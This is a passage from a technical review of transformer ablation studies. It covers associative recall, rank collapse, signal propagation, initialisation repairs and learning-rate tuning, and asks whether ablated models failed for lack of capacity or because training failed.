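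The counting bound explains only a small part of the width that the gated convolutions needed. A sequence of 512 tokens holds at most 256 pairs, whose values amount to 3,328 bits. Two layers of width 52 could pass on that many bits at 32-bit precision, and 52 is about a tenth of the width at which the trained networks succeeded. Some of the difference may come from which functions gated convolutions can compute, and some may come from training. Okpekpe and Orvieto later revised part of these results using a finer search over learning rates.

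### Recall in language models

Arora and colleagues also measured how much recall matters for ordinary text. They trained 17 language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile. They counted a token (a word or word piece) as a recall token if it completed a pair of neighbouring tokens that had already occurred in the same text but was uncommon in the training data. For example, if a text mentions "Tim Rice" twice, the second "Rice" is a recall token.

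Recall tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on them, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion had 3.43. For a convolution without gates, recall explained only about 40% of the gap, so this model had other weaknesses.

The researchers then added three attention layers to BaseConv. In some versions, attention acted only at selected positions. The table gives the perplexities of models with about 360 million parameters.

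| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| + attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| + attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| + attention at learned positions | 9.59 | 2.61 | 10.58 |
| + attention at every position | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Adding attention at repeated tokens removed most of the gap on recall tokens, but adding it at random positions did not. The often-quoted figure that such hybrids close 97.4% of the gap comes from the smaller models, which have about 165 million parameters. At that size, perplexity was 12.90 for BaseConv, 11.06 for the hybrid and 11.01 for attention throughout. At the larger size, the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap.

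These results show that a small amount of input-dependent mixing in the right places can repair most of the loss. They do not show that a network without such mixing lacks the capacity for associative recall, and the same caveat applies to the convolution that repaired one-layer transformers. The models all date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

### When training can choose the mixing weights

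The filters in Zoology are learned, while MixiT's mixing matrices stay random. A network that learns its mixing weights can give important positions large and clearly different coefficients, but MixiT is limited to the coefficients it drew. If a solution works with one random draw, suitable weights also exist for a network that can learn any mixing matrix. However, success with learned weights does not show that a network with random ones could succeed, and MixiT's failure is little evidence about learned mixing.

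Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, prove that learned fixed mixing is very powerful when the network is deep enough. In their transformers, attention weights come from the positions alone, and training can adjust them. The proof compares such a network with a group of $N$ computers that work in rounds. In each round, every computer processes its own data and then sends messages to others, and the data can determine who receives them. A transformer with position-only attention can simulate $R$ rounds with

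$$2R\,\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$$

layers and two heads for each unit of a computer's memory.

Messages may need a different route for each input, but the connections between positions never change. To handle this, the proof uses a Beneš network, a fixed arrangement of switches that can rearrange messages into any order. Each switch has two inputs and two outputs, and either passes its messages straight through or swaps them. The positional attention provides the wiring and the MLPs set the switches, so the MLPs make the choices that depend on the input, instead of the attention. One round of messages among 60 computers takes 12 layers.

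An earlier theorem by Sanford and colleagues showed that such computers can simulate a standard transformer. Back de Luca and colleagues combine the two results to show that, for any standard transformer with $L$ layers and $N$ positions whose heads are small enough relative to $N$, there is a positional transformer with order $L\log N$ layers and $N^2$ positions that simulates it. The result covers transformers with induction heads. The extra positions come from the method of proof and may be unnecessary. Like the other universality theorems, this one assumes that MLPs can be any size, so it does not settle whether a network of a given size has the capacity for associative recall.

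In experiments by Back de Luca and colleagues, positional transformers generalised better than standard ones to inputs unlike the training data when a fixed communication pattern suited the task. On induction tasks, both kinds did poorly on such inputs. Since the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, the team hypothesises that the shape of the loss makes them hard for the positional transformer to find.

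### MLP-Mixer on language and matching tasks

MLP-Mixer, an image recognition architecture, replaces attention with a second MLP that runs across positions instead of across the entries of one vector. This MLP's weights are learned and are the same for every input. Unlike MixiT's mixing step, it has nonlinear units, so it can do more than take a fixed weighted sum over positions.

*HyperMixer* (Mai, Pannatier and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of mixing on language tasks without pretraining. In SNLI, the model classifies how the meanings of two sentences are related. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same, and in SST, whether a sentence is positive or negative. The table shows validation accuracy averaged over ten seeds.

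| Mixing between positions | SNLI | QQP | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.0% | 75.9% | 79.7% |
| fixed Fourier transform, not learned | 75.3% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| MLP-Mixer, learned | 79.6% | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| attention | 80.9% | 82.8% | 79.0% |

On the tasks with two sentences, MLP-Mixer did much better than the unlearned Fourier mixing and about as well as attention. Learned weights may explain some of its advantage over Fourier mixing, but MLP-Mixer also has nonlinear mixing and 11 million parameters instead of 9.5 million. On SST, all the models scored about the same, including the one that never combined positions before the final average, so good sentiment scores are poor evidence about any kind of mixing.

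A toy task comes closer to recall. Each input is a line containing two triangles and two rectangles of different heights, and the network has to redraw every shape at the average height of its kind. To do this, it must find the other shape of the same kind, wherever that is on the line. MLP-Mixer solved the task, but it needed 5 to 10 times as many training examples as attention to reach the same error. Mai and colleagues expected this, because MLP-Mixer has to learn to recognise each shape separately at every position, while attention uses the same matching rule everywhere. An experimenter with a small training set could easily have concluded that MLP-Mixer lacked the capacity to solve the task.

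### Linear maps and cellular automata

Learned fixed mixing can work better than attention when the relevant positions never change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task whose input is a row of 16 random bits. Each output bit indicates whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. These three positions differ from one output bit to the next but stay the same for every input. MLP-Mixer, which uses learned fixed mixing, learned the task about ten times as fast as a one-layer transformer. With rows of 32 bits, MLP-Mixer still made progress, while the transformer and all the other architectures tested stayed at their initial loss.

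The transformer apparently struggled to find the right attention pattern. In a harder version of the task, where each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues raised its attention scores for the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. On this task, a network with input-dependent attention did worse than one with fixed mixing, most likely because its training failed rather than because it lacked capacity.

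The ranking reversed on cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours, and the network has to infer this rule from earlier steps. The transformer could learn once how to look at neighbouring cells and apply this at every position, whereas MLP-Mixer probably had to learn it separately for each position. Both tasks use attention patterns that depend on position, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns that depend on content, such as induction heads, may behave differently.

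### Learning from examples in the input without attention

*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that networks can learn to match items without attention. Tong and Pehlevan gave plain MLPs, MLP-Mixers and transformers a list of labeled points and asked for the label of a new point that followed. The new point always belonged to the same cluster as at least one point in the list, so the task is a form of recall in which the query only has to resemble a stored key. They also tested the networks on new clusters and on clusters with swapped labels, to check that the networks were not just remembering each cluster's label.

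With enough computation, all three architectures reached almost zero loss. Each list held eight points but only two different labels, out of 32 possible. The plain MLPs first levelled off at the loss they would get by guessing between the two labels in the list, and reached near-zero loss only with more computation. On a related task, finding which of five points on a circle was closest to a query, plain MLPs learned with less computation than transformers.

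Plain MLPs failed to infer a linear relation when given more than 26 examples, while MLP-Mixer stayed close to the best possible error even with very long lists of examples. The networks received an unlimited supply of fresh training data, which favours architectures with less built-in structure.

These experiments show that models can learn to match a query to stored items without input-dependent attention, at least for short lists. But a plain MLP takes in the whole input at once and has separate trainable weights for every position, and MLP-Mixer learns how to combine positions. MixiT has neither advantage, so the experiments leave open whether training can produce recall when the mixing weights are random.

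## Can information or gradients vanish before training has begun?

A deep transformer's random initial weights can prevent it from learning. As the input passes through the layers, the vectors of different tokens can become so alike that later layers can hardly distinguish them. Gradients are the slopes of the loss, which the optimiser uses to compute each change to the weights, and they can shrink to almost nothing as they pass back through the layers. Researchers study both effects as signal propagation.

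Both matter for ablations because some of the parts that experimenters remove, above all skip connections, also keep the tokens distinct.

### How averaging makes tokens alike

Suppose that each layer replaces every token's vector $x_i$ by half of itself plus half of the average $\bar x$ of all tokens:

$$x_i'=\tfrac12 x_i+\tfrac12\bar x.$$

The average stays the same, so the difference between any two tokens halves:

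$$x_i'-x_j'=\tfrac12\,(x_i-x_j).$$

After ten layers the difference is 1/1,024 of what it was. Two tokens that start at 1 and 3 end at about 1.999 and 2.001.

With exact arithmetic, a later layer could magnify this difference by 1,024 and recover the original numbers, so averaging doesn't necessarily destroy the model's capacity to do a task. In bfloat16, however, both numbers round to 2, and later layers can't recover the difference.

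This process is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between pairs of tokens, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way.

Attention behaves much like averaging at the start of training. With the usual initial weights, the products of random queries and keys are close to zero, so the softmax produces nearly equal attention weights. If the attention weights were exactly equal and there were no skip connections, every position would receive the same average, making all tokens identical after one layer.

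### Attention without skip connections or MLPs

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that repeated attention can make tokens alike much faster than repeated halving. They subtract from the matrix of token vectors $X$ the closest matrix with identical rows, and call what remains the residual. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and no skip connections or MLPs,

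$$\|\operatorname{res}(X^L)\|\;\le\;c^{\,(3^L-1)/2}\;\|\operatorname{res}(X)\|^{\,3^L},\qquad c=\frac{4bH}{\sqrt d},$$

where $b$ is a limit on the size of the weights and $d$ is the query dimension. If $c=1$ and the residual starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Halving would leave 0.0625 after three layers.

The power of three arises because the residual enters each layer three times. The part that all tokens share gives every position the same attention pattern, so the patterns of two positions can differ only through differences between the tokens, which enter once through the queries and once through the keys. The resulting small difference in attention weights then multiplies the differences between the values.

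The theorem does not prove that attention-only networks lack capacity. Its bound shrinks with depth only if $c\,\|\operatorname{res}(X)\|^2$ is below 1, and training can increase the weights until the bound no longer rules anything out. In experiments, however, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas saw collapse well outside the range where the theorem guarantees it, in both trained and untrained networks.

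Skip connections counteract the collapse by adding shorter routes through the network. Without them, every route from input to output passes through one head in each layer. With them, a route can bypass any layer, and the number of routes that pass through exactly $l$ layers is

$$\binom{L}{l}H^l.$$

A 12-layer attention network with one head per layer has one path from input to output, and adding skip connections raises that to 4,096. One of these paths leaves the input unchanged, and twelve pass through only one layer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas conclude that deep attention networks with skip connections behave like a collection of shallow ones.

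"Attention Is Not All You Need" also shows that, with skip connections, infinitely many settings of the weights preserve differences between tokens at any depth. The simplest sets every value matrix to zero. This proves that such weights exist, but does not establish what happens at random initial weights. MLPs can slow the collapse of tokens towards a single representation because they can magnify the differences between them. Layer normalisation, according to the same analysis, does not prevent the collapse.

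### Why queries and keys stop learning

If all the vectors that a head can attend to are the same, its output doesn't depend on how it distributes its attention. Changing the queries or keys then has no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) proved this for attention that starts out uniform.

They also calculated what happens when the tokens are only partly aligned. For $n$ tokens of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average similarity $\rho$, the expected squared gradients of the attention output are proportional to

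$$\sigma^6\,(1-\rho)^2\quad\text{for queries and keys},\qquad \sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)\quad\text{for values}.$$

Raising the similarity from 0 to 0.9 makes the query gradient ten times smaller. In a sequence of 61 tokens, it also makes the value gradient about seven times larger. The network may then learn what each position passes on while its attention pattern hardly changes.

Freezing the query and key matrices does not avoid this problem. In Frozen-QK, training can change the attention weights only by changing the vectors those matrices multiply. But the output of a collapsed layer doesn't depend on the attention weights, so no gradient can reach the embeddings through them.

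Collapse in the later layers need not be permanent. The first layers still receive gradients, and a few training steps there could make the tokens distinct again in the later layers. Noci and colleagues found that deeper networks had more difficulty escaping collapse on a translation task.

### Scaling the output of each block

Skip connections slow the alignment of tokens, but the output that each attention block adds still pulls the tokens together. The formulas of Noci and colleagues give a simple result when the $n$ input vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. If the network multiplies the output of each attention block by $\alpha$ before adding it to the skip connection, the average similarity after $L$ layers is

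$$\rho_L=\frac{(1+\alpha^2)^L-1}{(1+\alpha^2)^L-1+n}.$$

The calculation assumes uniform attention, linear MLPs and no normalisation. The table applies it to 61 tokens, the length of the longest retrieval sequences in the 2025 study by Dong and colleagues. The query gradient is given relative to its value for perpendicular tokens of the same length.

| Layers | Similarity with $\alpha=1$ | Query gradient with $\alpha=1$ | Similarity with $\alpha=1/\sqrt L$ |
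|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 49% | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.985 | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| 24 | 0.999996 | 0.0004% | 0.03 |

Under these assumptions, the risk is small for two-layer models, but a 24-layer model without scaling could hardly adjust its attention at first. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt L$, the similarity stays low at any depth.

The average of unrelated vectors gets shorter as their number grows, so a network with skip connections aligns its tokens more slowly on longer sequences. But the attention operation itself gets worse with length. *Mind the Gap* (2024) traces this to a gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix, which causes tokens to collapse as the context grows and thereby speeds up collapse with depth. The paper proposes removing the dominant direction from every attention matrix.

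The factor $\alpha$ adds no capacity, because training could reach the same result by scaling down the value matrices, but it can still have a large effect on training. Noci and colleagues trained six-layer encoder-decoder transformers to translate German into English and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations.

| Optimiser and model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SGD, normalisation after each block | 31.36 |
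| SGD, no normalisation, scaled blocks | 32.79 |
| SGD, no normalisation, scaled blocks and rescaled attention scores | 35.69 |
| Adam, normalisation after each block | 35.39 |

SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent, while Adam adapts the step size to each weight. Someone who tried only the first setting might have concluded that the model could not do much better than 31. The last change for SGD multiplies the attention scores by a constant, which controls the size of the query and key gradients. Scaling the query matrices could produce the same attention scores, so the constant adds no capacity, and the gain from 32.79 to 35.69 came from better training.

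*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also recommends scaling each block by one over the square root of the depth. Another option it proposes is dropout, which sets random entries of the vectors to zero during training and keeps the similarity below 1. But dropout makes tokens differ partly by adding noise, which carries no information about the input. A lower similarity therefore doesn't always mean that more of the input has been preserved.

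### Attention that starts too even or too sharp

Larger initial queries and keys would make attention less uniform, but they can cause the opposite fault, entropy collapse. Each position then attends to only a few tokens, determined by the random initial weights. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes both faults in one theory.

They consider encoders and set the initial query and key weights so that the attention scores have a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the length of the sequence. For very wide networks and very long sequences, the behaviour changes abruptly at a critical value. For normalised tokens with average similarity $\rho$ it is

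$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}},$$

or about 1.41 in the first layer, where the tokens are nearly perpendicular. Below this value attention is spread over so many tokens that its outputs all become the same average. Above it, the sum of the squared attention weights approaches

$$\sum_j a_{ij}^2\;\to\;1-\frac{\beta_c}{\beta}.$$

One divided by this sum is roughly the number of tokens that receive attention. At $\beta=1.8$, that number is about five, however long the sequence is.

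Giorlandino and Goldt tested the theory on BERT-style encoders that had to fill in missing words in simple children's stories. The skip strength in the table is the factor by which a layer multiplies its input before adding the attention output.

| Layers | Query and key scale $\beta$ | Skip strength | Did it train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1.0 | no (rank collapse) |
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2.0 | yes |
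| 12 | 1.8 | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | no (entropy collapse) |

The value 0.02 corresponds to the standard initialisation in the Hugging Face library, so a very deep network of this kind can fail with default settings. Stronger skip connections fixed rank collapse but not entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt used 12 layers for the last row because signals pass safely through that depth, so rank collapse could not explain the failure.

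The first two rows are an unusually clear case of failed training. BERT normalises the vectors after adding the attention output $S$ to the skip connection, and normalisation removes any common factor. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Norm}(S+1.5\,X)=\operatorname{Norm}\!\left(\tfrac{S}{1.5}+X\right).$$

If we ignore the small constant that practical normalisation adds, the network with a skip strength of 1.0 can shrink its value matrices to compute everything that the one with 1.5 computes. It therefore had the capacity for whatever the repaired network learned, but training from the default initialisation did not find those weights. All runs used one learning rate and a single pass through the data, so a different schedule might also have let it learn.

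The theory also implies that the query and key gradients vanish for long sequences whenever $\beta$ is below the critical value, even if the incoming tokens are distinct. In finite sequences this happens below about half the critical value. Transformers normally start in this range but still learn. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that the embeddings receive gradients through the skip connections from the first step. Once the embeddings have changed, the tokens are no longer arranged as the theory assumes, and the queries and keys can start to learn. An ablation that removes the skip connections also removes this way for the queries and keys to start learning.

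Training can change the scale of the query and key matrices in a complete transformer, but in Frozen-QK the scale stays at its initial value. Dong and colleagues (2025) did not search over this scale, and Frozen-QK still succeeded. If a similar frozen model fails, however, the scale is worth varying, because a poor choice could limit what the model can represent as well as slow its training.

### Shaped attention and removing the average

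Another way to prevent collapse is to change the attention operation so that it starts close to the identity, with each position mostly keeping its own vector. Giorlandino and Goldt describe shaped attention, which Noci and co-authors introduced in 2023, as an example of this approach. Its softmax temperature depends on the network's width, and its theoretical analysis omits layer normalisation. Giorlandino and Goldt object to this omission because the critical value $\beta_c$ falls as the vectors get longer, so normalisation protects against entropy collapse.

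They favour a simpler change, called gain control, which subtracts the average of all value vectors from the attention output. Uniform attention then contributes nothing instead of adding the same vector to every token. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer encoders with this change learned in settings where ordinary attention failed.

MixiT combines both ideas, since its mixing matrix is the identity plus small random weights with their average subtracted. Dong and colleagues proved that this mixing remains stable at initialisation as depth and width grow together. In the calculation behind the theorem, mixing leaves the expected dot product of two different tokens unchanged from one layer to the next, so the tokens do not tend to align.

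But tokens stay distinct more easily when they exchange little information, and in the retrieval model, MixiT's typical weight on another position is only about 0.004. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, 60 other positions together contribute a vector only about $\sqrt{60}\times0.004\approx0.03$ times as long as the position's own. Measuring token similarity would not reveal a problem in such a network, although very little of the information needed for retrieval has reached the query.

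### Training deep transformers without skip connections

The best test of whether a transformer needs skip connections for capacity or only for training is to remove them and repair the initialisation. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) did this with 36-block decoders on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before the repair, the training loss without skip connections levelled off at about 7.5, even with layer normalisation. That is a perplexity of around 1,800, so the network had probably learned little beyond how common each token is.

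Initializing attention to the identity would keep all tokens distinct, but a softmax can produce the identity only with extreme scores, and then no gradient reaches the queries and keys. Bobby He and colleagues tried three ways to avoid this problem.

Their simplest method, Value-SkipInit, replaces the attention matrix $A$ with $\alpha I+\beta A$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are trainable and start at 1 and 0. This adds a skip connection around the attention weights, so they don't count the method as strictly skipless.

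The other two methods choose the initial attention matrices of all the layers together. Without MLPs, the effect of the first $l$ attention layers on the tokens depends on the product $A_lA_{l-1}\cdots A_1$. The researchers set

$$A_l=L_l\,L_{l-1}^{-1},$$

so that neighbouring factors cancel and the product is simply $L_lL_0^{-1}$. They can then choose $L_l$ to give whatever similarities they want at each depth. In U-SPA, all pairs of tokens are equally similar, and the similarity rises slowly to 0.8 in the last block. In E-SPA, it falls with the distance between two tokens, so the vectors also reflect word order. With the default setting, tokens 100 places apart have a similarity of about 0.61 in the last block.

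The researchers obtain these matrices from a softmax by setting the initial query weights to zero, adding a fixed bias to the attention scores, and rescaling the output at each position by a fixed factor. Attention therefore starts the same for every input and becomes input-dependent as training changes the query weights.

| 36 blocks without skip connections | Training loss |
|---|---|
| No repair | about 7.5 |
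| Value-SkipInit | 3.17 to 3.32 |
| U-SPA | 2.99 to 3.25 |
| E-SPA | 2.79 to 3.00 |
| E-SPA with sigmoid units in the MLPs | 7.42 to 7.43 |

The ranges cover several activation functions, with and without layer normalisation. The last row shows that repairing attention may not be enough. The method treats the MLPs as if they left token similarities unchanged, which may be far from true with sigmoid units. The loss of 7.42 does not show that a skipless network with sigmoid units has no good solution.

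The repaired networks still learned slowly. On C4, a large collection of web text, a 32-block E-SPA network without skip connections or normalisation needed about five times as many steps as a standard transformer to reach the same training loss. On WikiText-103, repaired networks of 72 and 108 blocks had higher losses after 100,000 steps (3.25 and 3.42) than the 36-block one (3.12). After a million steps, the loss was 2.11 for the 72-block network, 2.20 for the 36-block one and 2.21 for the 108-block one.

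Removing normalisation hurt performance much less than removing skip connections. Bobby He and colleagues combined E-SPA with skip connections weighted to keep the size of the vectors constant. Without normalisation, this network reached a validation perplexity of 24.7 on C4 after 50,000 steps, the same as the standard transformer with normalisation.

These results make it very likely that the loss of 7.5 came from failed training. They don't quite prove that the original skipless network had the capacity for a loss near 3, because the repaired network keeps the fixed biases and rescaling factors. Bobby He and colleagues acknowledge that these additions make it a slightly different class of model.

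The same repair would break Frozen-QK. Its query weights are frozen, so if they started at zero they would stay there, attention would never depend on the input, and token mixing would be fixed. Small random query weights would avoid an exact zero, but they would also stay small.

### Depth and the random transformer

Dong and colleagues used signal propagation to explain why the random transformer, which trains only its embeddings and unembedding, performs worse as it gets deeper. They compared it with MixiT on decimal addition.

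| Layers | Random transformer | MixiT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 23.53% | 100% |
| 16 | 22.88% | 100% |

They also measured the covariance between the last-layer vectors of different tokens, using Wikipedia text. Higher values mean that the tokens are more alike.

| Layers | Random transformer | MixiT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00218 | 0.00088 |
| 4 | 0.01450 | 0.00260 |
| 8 | 0.02075 | 0.00210 |
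| 16 | 0.01946 | 0.00154 |
| 32 | 0.05438 | 0.00104 |

The random transformer's covariance is 25 times as high at 32 layers as at two, although it does not rise at every step. MixiT's stays low throughout. Dong and colleagues conclude that the random transformer suffers from rank collapse, which MixiT's mixing matrix avoids.

The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Covariance depends on both the length of the vectors and the angle between them, so we can't tell from a value of 0.054 how close the tokens are to being identical. The covariance measurements come from a language task, while the accuracies come from addition. Dong and colleagues also don't say whether they measured the covariance before or after training.

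A more serious problem is that the two models train different parts. MixiT trains its value matrices and MLPs, so a deep MixiT can compensate for a poor start by magnifying useful differences or adding almost nothing to the skip connection. The random transformer can't do this because its layers stay frozen at their initial values. Its attention also depends on the input, unlike MixiT's. The gap of about 77 percentage points at 8 and 16 layers therefore combines the effects of signal propagation and these other differences. A fairer comparison would freeze MixiT's value matrices and MLPs too, or scale the blocks of the random transformer and change nothing else.

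For the random transformer, signal propagation also affects capacity. Its frozen random layers cannot be trained to pass their input through unchanged, so the argument from image recognition that a deeper network can always match a shallower one does not apply. If these layers erase the difference between two inputs at the available precision, no unembedding can recover it. Training the embeddings might still preserve the difference, so a score of 23% does not by itself show whether the deep random transformer had no solution or training failed to find one.

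Rank collapse is a poor explanation for MixiT's failure at retrieval. The selected retrieval model had only two layers, and the same design learned addition perfectly with sixteen layers. The small contribution of other positions at initialization is a more plausible explanation.

### What to measure before training

An experimenter can check for these faults by passing a few batches through the untrained network and computing the gradients once. The complete transformer should get the same check, because some values that look alarming are normal.

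| Measured in each layer | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity between tokens | It approaches 1 with depth |
| Gradient norm of each group of weights | It is far smaller in some layers or groups than in the complete model |
| Entropy of the attention weights | It is close to 0 |

The entropy of the attention at position $i$ is $-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$. It is 0 if one token receives all the attention and about 4.1 if 61 tokens share it equally. High entropy is normal at the start of training because standard initialisation makes attention almost uniform. Entropy is undefined for MixiT because some of its mixing weights are negative.

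In a model with a causal mask, averaging token similarity over all pairs can hide collapse. The first position can attend only to itself and early positions to only a few others, so the whole sequence does not collapse together. Giorlandino and Goldt expect collapse mainly among the later tokens, which are the ones to check in retrieval because the query comes last. Measuring with dropout off keeps noise from making the tokens look more distinct than they are.

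Small gradients are less of a problem with Adam than with SGD, because Adam enlarges the steps for weights whose gradients are consistently small. Adam cannot help if the gradient is exactly zero or is mostly rounding error. In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices are not updated, so the gradient to examine is that of the attention scores.

None of the three measurements would detect that MixiT's positions exchange little information. A direct test is to change one value in the input and see how much the vector at the query position changes in each layer. If the vector changes by less than the rounding error, the network cannot use that value with its current weights.

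When a measurement looks bad, the experimenter can repair the initialisation and train again. If the repair changes only the starting values of trainable weights and the network then solves the task, the ablated network had the capacity and its earlier failure was a failure of training. The same conclusion holds for changes that the trainable weights could reproduce, such as the stronger skip connections in the 60-layer encoder. If the repair adds a fixed bias or changes the scale of frozen matrices, success proves capacity only for the repaired network, unless someone shows that the original can compute the same function.

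A successful repair does not necessarily reveal the cause of the failure. Scaling down a block can help for reasons unrelated to rank collapse, because it also changes how quickly the block's weights affect the output. Repeating the measurements after the repair shows whether the tokens and gradients changed as intended. A failed repair does not show whether the model lacks capacity, and even a well-initialized network may spend a long time on a loss plateau before it learns.

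## Was the learning rate tuned for the ablated model?

Even a well-initialised network can fail to learn if each training step changes its weights by too much or too little. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of these changes. In plain gradient descent, a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ becomes $w-\eta g$. The best rate depends on the network, so an ablation can shift it. If it does, an experimenter who reuses the rate tuned for the complete model is comparing a tuned network with an untuned one.

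### How an ablation changes the best rate

Suppose training has to make two weights $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, with the loss $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$. The gradient of each weight equals the error $e=a+b-1$, so one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the error to $(1-2\eta)e$. A rate of 0.5 removes the error in one step, and any rate above 1 makes it grow. If $b$ is frozen, one step changes the error to $(1-\eta)e$, so the best rate is 1. At a rate of 0.5, the frozen version only halves its error with each step.

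Freezing raised the best learning rate here because fewer weights were moving. Removing a normalisation step can lower the best rate. Suppose a weight multiplies an input that has size 1 with normalisation and size 10 without it. Without normalisation, the gradient for the same error is 10 times as large, and the curvature (how fast the gradient changes with the weight) is 100 times as large. The highest stable rate for gradient descent is therefore 100 times lower.

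Adam partly corrects for this, because it moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step whatever the size of its gradient. It doesn't correct for how many weights move together or how strongly each one affects the output. In MixiT, a weight that acts through the typical mixing coefficient of 0.004 must grow 250 times as large to contribute as much as one that acts directly. With Adam, that takes about 250 times as many steps at the same learning rate. In a real network, several layers can share this growth, so the slowdown is probably smaller. Still, a learning rate that suits the standard transformer may not suit MixiT.

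### What a shared rate does to a comparison

Tuning can change how architectures rank. Melis and co-authors (2018) tuned older recurrent language models with an automatic search and found that a standard LSTM outperformed newer designs that had seemed better. Narang and co-authors (2021) tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, mostly with the same training settings, and found that few of them helped much. Some might have done better if they had been tuned individually.

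*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for an architectural ablation. The researchers removed the MLPs from small language models and used the saved parameters for more attention layers. They ran a separate learning-rate sweep for each architecture. The table gives validation losses after 5 billion tokens with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

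| Learning rate | Attention only | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00015 | 2.361 | 2.305 | 0.056 |
| 0.0003 | 2.293 | 2.254 | 0.039 |
| 0.0006 | **2.267** | 2.230 | 0.037 |
| 0.0012 | 2.321 | 2.219 | 0.102 |
| 0.0024 | not tried | **2.199** | |
| 0.0048 | not tried | 2.216 | |

With each model at its own best learning rate, the difference is 0.068. At 0.0012 it is 50% larger, because that rate is too high for the attention-only model. The standard model's best rate is even higher, so reusing it for the ablated model would probably have made removing the MLPs look even more harmful.

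A shared grid usually favours the complete model, since experimenters tend to choose rates known to work for it. But it can also favour the ablated model. If Ndubuaku and colleagues had stopped after their first three rates, they would have measured a difference of only 0.037, because those rates did not include the standard model's best one.

Both models have about 24 million parameters, but the attention-only one has 20 layers and the standard one has four, so depth may explain some of the difference in their best learning rates. After 105 billion tokens, the difference in loss shrank to about 0.0055 in two of three pairs of runs, so a tuning error of 0.03 in loss could easily have hidden the result.

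The same study also removed the step that rescales queries and keys before their dot product. Training diverged at the learning rate tuned for the model with this step. Ndubuaku and colleagues limit their claim to that rate, although they call the step mandatory. A lower rate might have kept the ablated model stable.

Other recent studies also reuse learning rates across architectures. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) found that the best rate for 760-million-parameter models was 0.001 for one transformer block design and 0.0005 for another. For its ablations, however, it tuned the rate on one of these transformers and used that rate for the other models. Reusing a rate can make little difference to the loss. *Depth Memory* (2026) compared several kinds of skip connection at 400 million parameters. The standard network did best at 0.001 and two variants at 0.002, but the standard network's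 loss was only 0.0024 higher at 0.002. At 1.5 billion parameters, all the designs did best at 0.001.

### Mamba and Hyena on associative recall

On recall tasks, the learning rate can determine whether a model succeeds. Okpekpe and Orvieto did more than 3,000 training runs, using about 20,000 GPU hours. For MQAR, they used sequences of 64 to 512 tokens and six model widths. They swept the learning rate separately for each combination of architecture, width and sequence length, using three random seeds, and reported accuracy at the best rate.

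In Zoology, Arora and colleagues tried only four learning rates per architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto reran the Zoology code with those rates and then with a finer grid, which generally improved the recurrent models' results. Two-layer attention solved the task over a wide range of rates, but Mamba and Hyena stayed near zero accuracy at most rates and came close to perfect only within a narrow range. The working rates could therefore fall between the original four.

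The finer grid changed the conclusion most for Mamba. Earlier results had suggested that recurrent models need a width close to the sequence length. With a suitable learning rate, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width, so its earlier failures at those sizes came from training.

Hyena remained clearly behind attention at small widths. The counting bound for fixed mixing does not explain this gap. Even the hardest sequences, with 64 pairs, require a width of only 13 at 32-bit precision, and the smallest Hyena had a width of 64. Some other limit on Hyena's capacity may be responsible, or its training may have failed for reasons unrelated to the learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that recurrent models differ from transformers mainly in how well they train, but their evidence for this is stronger for Mamba than for Hyena.

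On a copying task, in which the network must repeat a whole string after a delimiter, Mamba also succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates. A transformer with rotary encoding again succeeded over a wide range.

### Decay as a possible cause

Mamba summarises earlier tokens in a state that it updates at every position. The input $X_j$ contributes to the output at a later position $i$ through a product:

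$$C_i\,A_iA_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j\,X_j.$$

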